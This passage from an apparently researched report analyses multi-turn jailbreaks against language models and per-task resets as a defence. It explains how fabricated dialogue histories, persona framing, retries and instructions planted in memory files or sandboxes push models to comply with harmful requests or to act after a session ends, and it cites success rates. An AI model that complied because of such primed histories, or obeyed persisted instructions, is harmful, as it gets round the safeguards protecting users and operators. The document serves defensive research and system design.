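| The full text pasted into one message, without speaker labels | 74.8 |
| The full text pasted into one message, with speaker labels | 74.6 |
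| The full attack, built from the original wording of the request | 57.2 |
| The rewritten request alone | 48.5 |
| The full attack, with a bare statement of agreement as the reply | 40.5 |

The rewritten request worked almost half the time with no history. Adding the invented reply and the follow-up raised the success rate by about 30 percentage points, which is the best estimate here of what priming contributed. The gain varied a lot between models. It was 46 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash but only 14 for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that already complied with 68% of the rewritten requests without the added turns.

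The researchers removed the reply and the follow-up together, so the 30 points can't all be credited to the reply. The version with a bare statement of agreement offers some further evidence. It kept a follow-up question but replaced the invented answer with an opening line that only promised to help, and it succeeded less often than the rewritten request alone. Miao and colleagues conclude that priming needs substantial content, not just a show of willingness. That seems right, although the follow-up asked for alternatives when there was no answer to refer to, which may also have lowered the rate.

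A model could also score well on such a test by repeating the harmful text it had just received. To check this, the team measured how many sequences of up to four words GPT-4o's replies shared with the invented ones. The overlap was a low 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model wasn't simply copying. The extended *Response Attack* points out that paraphrase would also give a low score, so the measure can't show how much of the harmful information was new.

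Pasting the whole dialogue into one message lowered the attack's success rate by only about four points, so a service can't stop fabricated histories just by rejecting assistant messages that its own model didn't write. A reset wouldn't help either, because the invented history and the harmful request arrive in the same task. Promptfoo's *Simulated Multi-Turn Priming Bypasses LLM Safety Alignment*, an entry in the security company's catalogue of attacks, describes the same approach used against newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An automated search evolves invented dialogues and submits each as a single request.

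### Training against a bad history

Safety training mostly teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and seldom shows them a conversation that already contains unsafe text and still calls for a refusal. Response Attack suggests that this gap might explain why its attack works. To try to fill it, the researchers generated 1,000 successful attack dialogues, used GPT-4.1 to write a safe refusal for the end of each, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on these dialogues mixed with 2,000 ordinary conversations. In the attack dialogues, they trained the model only on the final refusal, so that it wouldn't learn to imitate the harmful reply in the history.

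| Defence on Llama 3 8B | Direct version (%) | Scaffolding version (%) | ActorAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 76.0 | 78.0 |
| Rewording the input | 85.0 | 73.5 | 54.0 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 52.0 | 50.5 | – |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 48.0 | 47.0 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 8.5 | 2.0 | 34.5 |

OpenAI's filter checked only the final user message, while Llama Guard read the whole dialogue, yet their results were similar. Because the classifiers differ, this comparison can't show how much the extra context helped, but it does show that a filter that reads the history can still fail to detect that it is false.

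Fine-tuning did far better, and general knowledge and mathematics scores barely changed. But the researchers made the training dialogues with the same two versions of the attack that they later tested. ActorAttack is the fairer test, and it still succeeded on more than a third of goals. The knowledge and mathematics scores also don't measure whether the model has begun refusing harmless questions about an unpleasant passage, such as a moderator or historian might ask. These results all come from one small model. Unlike a reset, though, this kind of training can protect a model within a task.

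### Which parts of an attack matter

Zhang and colleagues designed their benchmark to find out why some multi-turn attacks work better than others. It splits each attack into a judge, an overall strategy, a method for writing messages, a method for repairing a refused message, and a rule for when to continue, retry, restart or stop. They can then replace one part without changing the rest.

They first compared five complete attacks under the equal limits and three-judge rule already described, allowing at most three retries per turn. The table shows the percentage of harmful behaviours on which each attack succeeded.

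| Target model | Crescendo | X-Teaming | Chain of Attack | ActorBreaker | Foot-in-the-door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 59.8 | 44.7 | 19.5 | 17.6 |
| GPT-5 | 18.3 | 25.2 | 11.3 | 10.7 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.5 | 59.1 | 40.3 | 17.6 | 28.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.9 | 39.0 | 34.6 | 18.9 | 22.6 |

ActorBreaker is a later name for ActorAttack, which Miao and colleagues list at 84.5% against GPT-4o, compared with 19.5% here. The higher figure comes from a test that allowed up to three separate conversations per goal and used a single judge. Foot-in-the-door's low rates also come mainly from the stricter judging. Under the same limits but with its own judge, it scored 79.3% against GPT-4o.

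Zhang and colleagues then started with Crescendo and swapped in parts from the other attacks. Replacing its method for writing messages reduced success substantially, while changing the repair method or the stopping rule had moderate effects. Crescendo and X-Teaming base each new message on the model's last reply, while the other three attacks use messages planned in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why Crescendo and X-Teaming did best. That is plausible, but a comparison of five attacks that also differ in other ways can't prove it.

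Another experiment suggests that an attacker can gain as much from rerunning one good method as from inventing new ones. X-Teaming uses several AI agents to devise many strategies, and an attacker can switch to a new one after each failure. Crescendo has one fixed strategy, but a language model writes its messages with some randomness, so repeated runs take different paths. When the researchers gave both the same repair method and stopping rule, Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs. X-Teaming improved more slowly and eventually reached about the same rate.

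The team combined Crescendo's method for writing messages with X-Teaming's repair method and stopping rule. The hybrid, CrescendoX, succeeded more often than both on 19 of 21 models, and it beat Crescendo by more than 20 points on several, including Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4.1 Fast. The comparison used only one judge, so the success rates are probably too high, but the ranking is good evidence that the analysis had identified parts that affect how often attacks succeed.

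An attacker who adapts to each reply needs those replies to stay in the context, and a reset at the right moment would remove them. But a reset doesn't limit the number of attempts. X-Teaming's attackers already abandon conversations that go badly and restart with an empty history, so a reset may even help them by clearing a transcript full of refusals.

### Do the turns themselves matter?

Ha and colleagues tested whether spreading a request over several turns makes an attack stronger, as many researchers assume. They started with 537 successful jailbreak conversations that professional testers had written by hand, and condensed each into a single message. Each message left out the model's replies and presented the user's messages as a bulleted list, a numbered list or a piece of Python code, with an instruction to answer every item in order. A response counted as harmful if an automated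 judge gave it at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a threshold they chose to match human judgements.

| Model | Original conversation (%) | Bulleted list (%) | Numbered list (%) | Python code (%) | Best of the three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 81.4 | 68.2 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5 | 83.2 | 87.3 | 88.6 | 95.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0 | 63.1 | 62.6 | 59.2 | 70.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1 | 88.8 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 95.9 |

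Ha and colleagues emphasise the last column, where the condensed prompts beat the original conversations on every model, by up to 17.5 points. But there the single-message attack gets three attempts at each goal, while the conversation gets only one. Taken individually, the formats beat the original in six of the twelve comparisons and lost in six. All three did better than the original on Mistral 7B and worse on Llama 3 70B.

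The condensed prompts look even weaker if only the most harmful responses count. In ten of the twelve comparisons, a smaller share of responses received the maximum score of 1.0 than with the original conversation. On GPT-4o mini, the share fell from 31.7% to between 15.6% and 22.9%. The claim that condensed prompts are better at evading safety classifiers has the same problem. Llama Guard missed 66.1% of the original conversations and between 56.6% and 58.5% of the condensed prompts, depending on the format. Only the best-of-three figure, 71.0%, was higher.

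Even so, the condensed prompts were nearly as effective as the conversations, and sometimes more effective, without any replies from the model to build on. This is strong evidence that an attack doesn't always need a real exchange. However, the test was somewhat unfair to conversations, because the testers had written their messages in response to other models' replies, and Ha and colleagues replayed them without adjusting the later messages to the new model's replies. The results also depended on the tactic. Irrelevant instructions that distract the model became more effective in a single message, while telling the model to continue from its own refusal seemed to need separate turns.

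Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *MultiBreak*, a benchmark of 10,389 attack conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 distinct harmful aims. To build it, they trained language models to write attacks, tried these on several target models, kept the successful ones, rewrote those with mixed results and trained the attack writers again. For comparison, they had a different system, ADV-LLM, write single-turn attacks for the same aims as the conversations of each length. The conversations succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of turns. In the five categories of harm where single-turn attacks did worst, success rates were up to 44.8 percentage points higher with six turns.

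This comparison has several weaknesses, all of which favour multi-turn attacks. Different systems wrote the single-turn and multi-turn attacks, so part of the gap may reflect the quality of the writing. The multi-turn conversations had also been selected for success. The 44.8-point figure comes from categories that Song and colleagues picked because the single-turn success rate was lowest there. If that rate was low partly by chance, a second measurement would tend to be higher even if multi-turn attacks were no more effective.

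The measured success rate also depends on which model judges the responses. For first attempts against a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Llama Guard classified 83.3% of the benchmark's attacks as successful, while GPT-4o mini classified 26.6% as successful. Song and colleagues had people check a sample of the DeepSeek model's responses. Llama Guard's labels matched the human labels 77% of the time, but it marked 60% of the harmless responses as harmful. GPT-4o mini marked no harmless responses as harmful, but its labels matched the human labels only 13% of the time because it missed so many harmful responses.

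Moving an attack from one message to many changes several things. The context holds more text, some of it written by the model. The attacker can read each reply before writing the next message. The attacker often gets more attempts too, since the model may comply at any turn. *One-Shot is Enough* removes the model's replies and the division into turns, but its best result uses more attempts. *MultiBreak* uses prewritten conversations, so its attacks can't adapt to the model's replies, but it changes the attack's author as well as the number of turns.

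Response Attack comes closest to isolating the effect of dividing an attack into turns, because the pasted version keeps all the text, including the invented reply. The four-point difference between the two versions suggests that message boundaries matter little, while the 30-point drop without the reply and follow-up suggests that the content matters a good deal. On this evidence, extra turns help an attacker mainly by adding useful text, feedback and further attempts. A reset removes the text left by earlier tasks, but an attacker who still has that text can paste it into the next task.

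### Rates on recent commercial models

In May 2026, the networking company Cisco published *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with 30,090 single-turn prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Across the models, multi-turn success rates ranged from 7.9% to 88.3%, and single-turn rates from 2.2% to 64.9%. The table shows eight of the models.

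| Model | Single-turn success (%) | Multi-turn success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1 | 7.9 |

A low single-turn success rate doesn't guarantee a low multi-turn one. GPT-5.4 resisted nearly all the single prompts but failed against about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the same two researchers had found in an earlier study of models with downloadable weights that multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn ones. Amazon's three Nova models didn't follow this pattern and resisted multi-turn attacks much better than single-turn ones.

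These gaps don't isolate the effect of multiple turns. Conley and Chang ran both kinds of test on the same models but didn't match each conversation to a single prompt with the same goal, and they call their design comparative rather than causal. They also chose prompts partly for difficulty, so the rates don't estimate how often such attacks succeed in everyday use. The rates don't apply directly to finished products either, because those may add their own instructions and filters.

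The multi-turn figures also use an unusual unit, the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and each conversation contained 4.8 attacks on average. For Claude Opus 4.5, a rate of 11.2% could mean that only about 11% of conversations included a successful attack, if the successes were concentrated in as few conversations as possible. The share would be about 54% if each success fell in a different conversation and this model's conversations were of average length. These rates therefore can't be compared directly with the per-goal rates from HarmBench.

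Success rates depended far more on the model than on the form of the attack. Conley and Chang compared five strategies across 15 models and found that average success rates ranged from 20.0% for Crescendo to 29.9% for role-play. Within each strategy, however, the gap between the most and least vulnerable models was at least 79 percentage points. Turning on reasoning, which lets the model work through a problem before it answers, roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast.

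In July 2026, news reports presented Cisco's work as a finding about biological weapons. Constantin (2026) writes in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, and gives success rates of up to 88%. The May report covers a much wider range of harms and mentions no five-turn limit, so the July coverage may describe separate tests. If the 88% does come from the May report, it is the success rate across all types of harm for Grok with reasoning turned off, and Grok isn't one of the three chatbots Constantin names.

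In Cisco's tests, 23.5% of multi-turn attacks succeeded against GPT-5.2, and between 11% and 14% succeeded against the three Claude 4.5 models. Jargon's success rate exceeded 93% across a group of models that included GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5. The judges and units differ, so the size of the gap means little. But a company that relied on the Cisco figures alone could badly underestimate what a determined attacker can achieve within a single task.

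## What has to be reset, and where does one task end?

A full reset has to clear more than the conversation, and someone has to decide when each task ends. We can judge whether a reset is complete only if we have stated exactly what it should achieve.

### The isolation property

Let x be the input to a task, y everything the assistant produces in response, including its tool calls, and h everything that happened in earlier tasks. Per-task isolation aims to ensure that

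p(y | x, h) = p(y | x, h′) for all histories h and h′

as long as the model, system prompt, tools and settings stay the same. The expense assistant should be exactly as likely to approve a given claim after fourteen lenient decisions as after none. The equation compares probabilities because a model's answers can vary even when the context is identical.

Computer security has an older version of this idea, called non-interference. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. For a reset, the first group is the earlier tasks and the second is the later task. Ryan and Schneider, in *Process Algebra and Non-interference*, credit the concept to Goguen and Meseguer and note that it ran into problems with systems whose behaviour isn't fully determined by their inputs. Language models are such systems, so *PACE* (2026), which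 proposes a security layer for agents that use tools, uses a probabilistic version as its standard. Two contexts that differ only in a secret should lead to outputs that no observer can tell apart beyond a small bound, δ. If the same standard is applied to earlier tasks instead of secrets, a δ of 0.01 would mean that no history could change the chance of approving a claim by more than one percentage point.

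Priming mainly threatens integrity, which *SPA* (2026), another proposal for securing agents, explains as the requirement that untrustworthy data should not influence actions that need more trustworthy inputs. Leaking secrets is a breach of confidentiality. A reset can help with both, since a later task can't reveal or act on text it never receives.

Software can guarantee the isolation property without anyone knowing how strongly the model reacts to priming. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, describe how an agent's context is put together. In slightly simplified notation,

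C = A(I, H, S, x)

where I is the fixed instructions, H is the history of the current session, S is whatever stored state the software loads, x is the current input and A is the program that combines them. If H starts empty and S is the same for every task, neither C nor the model's output depends on earlier tasks. This argument fails if the agent can open a file or query a database that an earlier task changed.

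The property also has inherent limits. An assistant that approves every claim satisfies it. A fabricated history pasted into a claim is part of x, so a reset does not remove it. Because the equation covers all histories, it rules out useful influence from earlier tasks as well as harmful influence.

### Where state survives

Xie and colleagues distinguish state that survives a session from state that the software loads into a later context. A note on a disk does not affect the model until the software loads it. A reset can therefore delete stored state or stop later tasks from reading it.

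| Where the state is | What a reset does | What is easy to forget |
|---|---|---|
| Message history | Starts with an empty transcript | Saved transcripts that someone can resume |
| Summaries | Deletes them along with the original turns | A summary can preserve the effect of turns that no longer exist |
| Memory stores | Empties the store or blocks access to it | Notes that load automatically in a new chat |
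| Retrieved notes | Restores the searchable collection to a fixed version | Documents that the agent added to the collection itself |
| Files and working folders | Replaces them with clean copies | Scripts, instruction files and scheduled jobs |
| Tool sessions and logins | Logs out, closes connections and cancels access tokens | Browser cookies, open documents and background processes |
| Permissions granted earlier | Returns to the default permissions | Approvals that last for a whole session |
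| Other agents' messages | Empties inboxes and queues | Messages that arrive after the reset |
| Per-user fine-tuning | Loads the original weights | Deleting a conversation doesn't undo training on it |

Per-user fine-tuning is the only entry that changes the model itself. Starting a new chat usually clears only the message history. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark for agents with a lasting identity, puts each agent through 32 new conversations that share the same saved state, so dialogue doesn't carry over but changes to the agent's files do. A follow-up test also resets the saved state before every answer.

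An attack can survive a reset that clears only the conversation. Xie and colleagues discarded a session's conversation and kept only the sandbox, the isolated computing environment in which the agent worked. Instructions planted in that session still achieved the attacker's aim in a later one in 41.9% of cases on average.

Some of this state takes effect without a user request. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) describes software that silently adds a memory file to the system prompt at the start of every session. The agent can edit that file, so whatever it writes there becomes a standing instruction. By default, the software also wakes the agent every 30 minutes and tells it to do the jobs listed in a second file, which the agent wrote itself. If a reset misses this second file, the agent can start new work left over from an old task with no user present. Agents can also save reusable skills,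 such as scripts and templates, which *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tracks separately from user profiles and ordinary memories.

Access rights are even easier to overlook because they don't look like memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent state, found that researchers usually treat credentials as configuration, and that there is almost no work on revoking access tokens once their authority has lapsed. Suppose the expense assistant gets access to the payroll system to check one claim and keeps it afterwards. The assistant then starts the next claim with an empty context but more access than it needs.

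A reset can leave a cache in place if deleting it would not change the probabilities of the model's outputs. Providers often keep a prompt cache, which stores the intermediate calculations for text that many requests share, such as a system prompt. This cache can stay, because reusing the calculations saves time and money and the model would have calculated essentially the same numbers anyway. A cache of web pages or earlier answers has to be cleared, because it can put text into the context that a clean run would not have contained.

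### A reset, step by step

For claim 15, the $610 dinner, a full procedure might work like this:

1. The software creates a new sandbox from a fixed template. It contains the system prompt, the $40 rule and an empty working folder.
2. The software adds claim 15 and its attachments, which it finds by claim number. No earlier model output affects the selection.
3. The software lets the assistant read those files and return a decision. The assistant can't make payments, send messages or save notes.
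4. The assistant reviews the claim, with a limit on time and on the number of steps.
5. Ordinary code checks the result. The decision must be "approve", "reject" or "refer to a person", and the code blocks any approval of a meal over $40 if the receipt field is empty.
6. The software records the decision, cancels the assistant's access, stops any remaining processes and deletes the sandbox. It keeps a log for auditors, which later tasks can't read.

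The check in step 5 would also stop the $46 lunch, which a reset alone can't do. In this example, a few lines of code may protect the company more than the reset does. But code can't easily decide whether a client dinner was a reasonable expense. Where a decision needs judgement, output checks catch less, and what the model has read beforehand matters more.

Disposal has to happen in the right order. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026), a system that reuses desktop environments for training agents, first freezes the old session and clears any pending input, saves and background work. It then prepares clean files and a clean user profile, and checks that the new environment is ready before sending anything to it. Delayed requests from the old session can't reach the new one. Even with separate files, a document still open in memory could bring its old contents into the next session.

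Restarting an agent after a failure carries a different risk, because it may repeat an action that nobody can undo. *Always-On Agents* describes how an agent restored from a saved point may word a request slightly differently the second time. An outside service can then treat the request as new and carry it out again. If the expense assistant could make payments, an employee might get the same $610 twice. The reset therefore has to preserve the record of completed payments.

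### Where to draw the line

A company could give the expense assistant a fresh start at several different points.

| Fresh start for each | What can still carry over | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Nothing from earlier messages | The clerk can't ask a follow-up question |
| Task (one claim) | Nothing from other claims | The assistant can't notice duplicate claims |
| Session (one morning's claims) | Leniency from earlier that morning | Results depend on the order of the claims |
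| User (one clerk) | Leniency from any of the clerk's earlier sessions | Priming can build up for months |
| Data source (one document) | Nothing from other documents | The assistant can't compare a receipt with the claim form |

The entries are for a reset that also clears all the other state. A system can also combine boundaries, for example by separating users and then separating each user's tasks.

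Consumer products generally separate memory by user. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude tie stored memories to an account. Mem0, a memory service for developers, keeps everyone's memories in the same physical store and filters what each request can retrieve by user, agent, session and app labels. Separating memory by user keeps one customer's text from reaching another, but text from one task can still reach the same customer's next task. It would not protect the expense assistant, because all the employees' notes pass through a single clerk's account.

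Task boundaries that are too wide can also cause software to treat more output as untrusted than necessary. In the systems described by *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), software labels each message by how far to trust it, and a model's response takes on the labels of everything in its context. This is safe but can be overly cautious, since one untrusted email can make all later output untrusted. A fresh context removes the problem, provided that nothing derived from the email goes into it.

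If boundaries are too narrow, a user returning to a related task has to explain the data, tools, rules and output format again. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) identifies this repetition as the main source of both user frustration and wasted tokens when software discards a whole session. Narrow boundaries can also hide warning signs, such as the earlier signals of distress that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to notice. Users who find a reset too inconvenient may paste the old conversation back in, which restores the carry-over without any checks.

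A possible compromise is to clean the context instead of discarding it. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this each time a tool returns text. It reruns the agent's next step with that text altered, without carrying out any real actions. If the planned action depends on that text, it removes the instructions from the text, keeps the relevant facts and lets the agent continue. In tests on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark, no attack succeeded, and the agents still completed an average of 76% of users' tasks under attack. However, the method needs extra model runs and doesn't cover hostile users, who are the main concern in most of the priming attacks described so far.

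Who can declare a new task also matters. An honest user may forget to start a new chat, and a hostile one may stay in the old chat to keep its priming or start a new one to clear earlier refusals. Letting the model decide is also risky, because earlier priming could affect its decision. The safest signal comes from outside the conversation, such as a new claim number in the expense system. Even then, an attacker who can submit claims can create as many new tasks as the system accepts.

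### Bing's limit on turns

In February 2023, Microsoft introduced one of the best-known resets in a consumer product, limiting its new Bing chatbot to five turns per session and 50 per day (*The new Bing & Edge*). The chatbot was just over a week old, and Prakash (2023), in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*, reported that users had begun to find it moody. After five turns, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic, and the context had to be cleared "so the model won't get confused". Microsoft said the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns. It soon raised the session limit to six, added a turn counter and said it intended to raise the limit further.

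The turn limit was meant to improve reliability, but it also restricts gradual attacks. In the earlier permissive-mode example, an attacker with five turns could use four for priming, raising the probability of that mode to only 7.5% before the harmful request. But the limit doesn't stop someone from pasting a long fabricated history into one message. Fifty turns a day also allowed ten full sessions, each with a clean start. And because the software counted turns instead of identifying tasks, it could interrupt a long task or leave two short ones in the same context.

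### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) bases the boundary on what an agent can do. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within a session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

If a job needs all three properties and the agent can't start a new session with a fresh context window, Meta says the agent must not work autonomously and needs supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a spam message containing hidden instructions, searches the user's inbox and forwards private messages to the attacker. Removing any one of the three properties stops this attack.

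An agent can sometimes change its combination of properties without starting a new context. Meta suggests that an agent could browse the web with no access to private data, then permanently give up outside communication before opening internal systems. The untrusted web text remains in the context and can distort the agent's answers, but the agent can no longer send private data out.

Meta defines the new session by its fresh context window. A fresh window is enough only if untrusted text doesn't return through memory, files or a summary. If the email assistant saves the spammer's instructions as a note and loads that note into the next session, that session has untrustworthy input from the start. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't cover every risk, and that a design that satisfies it can still fail if a user approves a warning without reading it.

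### One compartment per app

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) divides an assistant by app. Each app runs in its own compartment with its own model instance and memory. A central hub receives the user's request, chooses the app and passes messages between compartments with the user's permission. The parts that carry these messages are ordinary programs, so instructions in malicious text can't make them break the rules.

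The researchers compared this design with a version in which all the apps shared one context, using GPT-4 for both. In one test, a malicious ride-sharing app told the model to add $10 to a competitor's fares. This worked when the apps shared a context but not when they were isolated. Of 1,598 attacks, 20.2% succeeded against the shared version. IsolateGPT showed a permission request in 7.6% of cases, always with a warning, so an attack could succeed only if the user ignored it. The two versions scored equally well on tasks that used apps, and isolation added less than 30% to the running time for about three-quarters of queries.

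Some of the attacks had to compromise two apps in turn. In the shared version, the first step succeeded between 39% and 45% of the time, depending on the data the attacker wanted. When it did, the second step succeeded about 81% of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that longer contexts may make models easier to manipulate, or that a prompt that has worked once is likely to work again. The higher rate is consistent with carry-over from one app to the next, but it could also arise because the attacks that succeeded at the first step were stronger to begin with.

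IsolateGPT doesn't isolate tasks from one another by default. The hub and the compartments keep their memories between tasks, so a poisoned email could still influence the email app's next task. A private mode starts a compartment without earlier context. Wu and colleagues excluded attacks that stay within one app, and they refreshed the system after every attack, so their figures don't measure carry-over between tasks.

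### Separating the model from untrusted text

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. In the action-selector pattern, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. In plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of actions before reading any untrusted data, and in code-then-execute it writes the plan as a program. These patterns control what the agent does, but untrusted text can still affect details such as the wording of an email.

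The map-reduce pattern is the closest to a per-task reset. The software gives each document to a separate model that has no dangerous tools and can return only a restricted answer. If the task is to collect a month's invoices, for example, each model answers only whether its file is an invoice, and another step combines the results. A malicious file can cause its model to misclassify it, but it can't affect how the system treats any other file. The expense procedure uses the same design, with one claim in place of one file.

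In the dual LLM pattern, a model with tools never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a second model that has no tools. Ordinary software gives the first model only placeholder names for the second model's results, so the first model can have a tool send a message to an address without seeing the address.

The context-minimisation pattern resets part of the model's context during a task. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to win a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, the software deletes the customer's message, and the model writes its reply from the database result. The software must also delete anything the model derived from the message that could carry the injected text. In a medical example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the model's summary of a patient's symptoms can still contain an injected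 instruction. They suggest deleting the summary or restricting it to fixed fields with no free text.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the six design patterns with ten worked examples. They argue for the patterns by reasoning about what each design makes impossible, rather than by testing attacks. Agents built this way are less flexible because they can't handle arbitrary tasks. The researchers think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as these agents depend on the current kind of language model.

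### Subagents in coding tools

Coding assistants now commonly pass part of a job to a subagent, a separate run of a model with its own context. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, noted in March that many coding agents support this. The main reason is reliability. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, logs and notes can bury useful information in the main conversation and make the session less dependable.

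In Claude Code, a normal subagent starts with a "fresh, isolated context window", according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. That window excludes the conversation, the files Claude has already read and the main conversation's automatic memory. But it usually includes the project's instruction files and, in a code repository, a snapshot of recent changes. It also includes a task description written by the main model, which has everything so far in its own context. If the expense assistant worked this way, a primed main model could write in the task description that Leeds doesn't need receipts, and the subagent would start with the old precedent in its context.

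Several features weaken the separation further. A fork, a type of subagent that Claude can start on its own by default, copies the entire conversation. Users can give a subagent a memory that lasts across conversations, and Claude can resume most finished subagents with their full history. A subagent also works in the same folder as the main conversation unless the user requests a separate copy of the repository. When a subagent finishes, Claude Code checks its report for text that imitates system messages and marks the report as carrying no authority from the user. Anthropic warns that this check doesn't determine whether the content is malicious.

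Permissions often carry over too. If a user approves a background subagent's request for the rest of the session, Claude Code applies the approval to the main conversation as well. According to OpenAI's guide to configuring subagents, a new Codex subagent inherits the parent session's sandbox rules and any approval settings the user has changed during the session, even if the subagent's own definition specifies different ones. Codex also has an experimental feature that reads a spreadsheet, starts one subagent per row and can require each to return its result in a fixed format. With one claim per row, this would come close to the expense procedure, except that each subagent would start with the permissions of the session that launched it.

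## How much does removing the history help, and how can that be measured?

The most direct evidence comes from an attack tested both with and without its conversation history. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) describes STAR, a procedure for leading a model step by step from refusing a request to fulfilling it. Removing the history weakened STAR more than removing any other part of it, but most attacks still succeeded.

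### How STAR works

Li and colleagues describe a conversation as a path through hidden states. ("State" here means the model's internal condition during a conversation, not the files and notes left by earlier work.) The model starts in state z₀ and moves to a new state zₜ with each turn. Each move can bring it closer to or further from the boundary between states in which it refuses and states in which it complies. Nobody can observe zₜ directly, so the researchers use the transcript as a stand-in.

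Before the first turn, a helper model rewrites the harmful request in milder words and invents a professional persona for whom the request would seem normal. For a request about fake product reviews, the persona was a digital marketing consultant called Dr. Amelia. Each prompt then contains the persona, the history so far and a new question. GPT-4o scores every reply from 1 to 5, and the attack succeeds if any reply scores 5 within seven turns. If the score falls, STAR tries up to three other wordings. If the target refuses, STAR puts a harmless substitute in the history so that later prompts don't contain the refusal.

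The table shows success rates on 50 requests from HarmBench.

| Target model | STAR (%) | X-Teaming (%) | Crescendo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.5 | 94.3 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0 | 67.9 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96.1 | 87.4 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.0 | 85.5 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 85.5 | 84.9 | 62.0 |

On the 100 requests of a second collection, JailbreakBench, STAR succeeded 94% of the time against Llama 3 8B, 96% against GPT-4o and 100% against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

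These target models date from 2024 or early 2025. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) ran X-Teaming for five turns against newer models. The attack succeeded on 13.8% of goals with GPT-5.6 Luna, 23.9% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 46.5% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their turn limit and goals differed from those in the STAR study, but the gap is too large to treat STAR's headline rates as current. STAR also relied on a single judge, GPT-4o, which scored its own replies when it was the target.

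### Taking the history away

Li and colleagues then removed one part of STAR at a time, using Llama 3 8B and JailbreakBench.

| Part removed | Reported drop in success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Accumulated history | 25.5 |
| Retries after a falling score | 19.7 |
| Persona | 17.8 |
| Feedback that keeps a promising line of questions going | 14.7 |
| Milder wording of the request | 11.6 |

It isn't clear whether these figures are percentage points or percentages of the original rate. The chart's label, a change in the failure rate, suggests points. Subtracting 25.5 points from the 94% that STAR achieved on the same model and requests leaves 68.5%, while a relative drop of 25.5% leaves about 70%. Either way, the attack still worked on more than two-thirds of the requests with no history.

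One reason is that each isolated prompt could still include the persona and the milder wording, and the attacker had several chances. For example, if each of seven queries had an independent 15% chance of success, at least one would succeed 68% of the time.

This ablation removes the history at every turn, whereas a per-task reset removes it only at task boundaries. If all seven turns fit into one task, a reset wouldn't interrupt the attack. Li and colleagues also designed STAR for a target that has a history and did not redesign it for one without. An attacker who expected a blank context would probably write self-contained prompts and do better than 68.5%.

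The third difference is that STAR's template puts the edited transcript inside each new prompt and the ablation removes it from there, whereas a real reset deletes only what the assistant's software has stored. An attacker who keeps a copy of the transcript can paste it into the next task, as with the fabricated histories in Response Attack. The 25.5% figure is therefore best read as a measure of how much this attack depended on its history, and it may overstate what a reset would achieve against an attacker who adapts.

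The Response Attack study has a similar limitation, because its 30-point drop came from removing the follow-up request along with the invented reply.

### The same request after a different history

Removing the history changes the whole course of a conversation. To isolate the effect of the history, Li and colleagues kept the final request fixed and changed only what came before it. They shuffled the earlier scenes, cut each scene to 30% or 50% of its length, or kept only the last one or two scenes.

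Shuffling the history substantially reduced compliance even though the content was the same, and shortening the history also reduced it. Li and colleagues conclude that the order in which a conversation develops matters as well as its content. This is a reasonable reading, but shuffling also makes a story incoherent, and that alone could weaken an attack. Ding and colleagues found that shuffled coding sessions shifted a model's manner about as much as sessions in the original order, so the importance of order may depend on the behaviour being measured.

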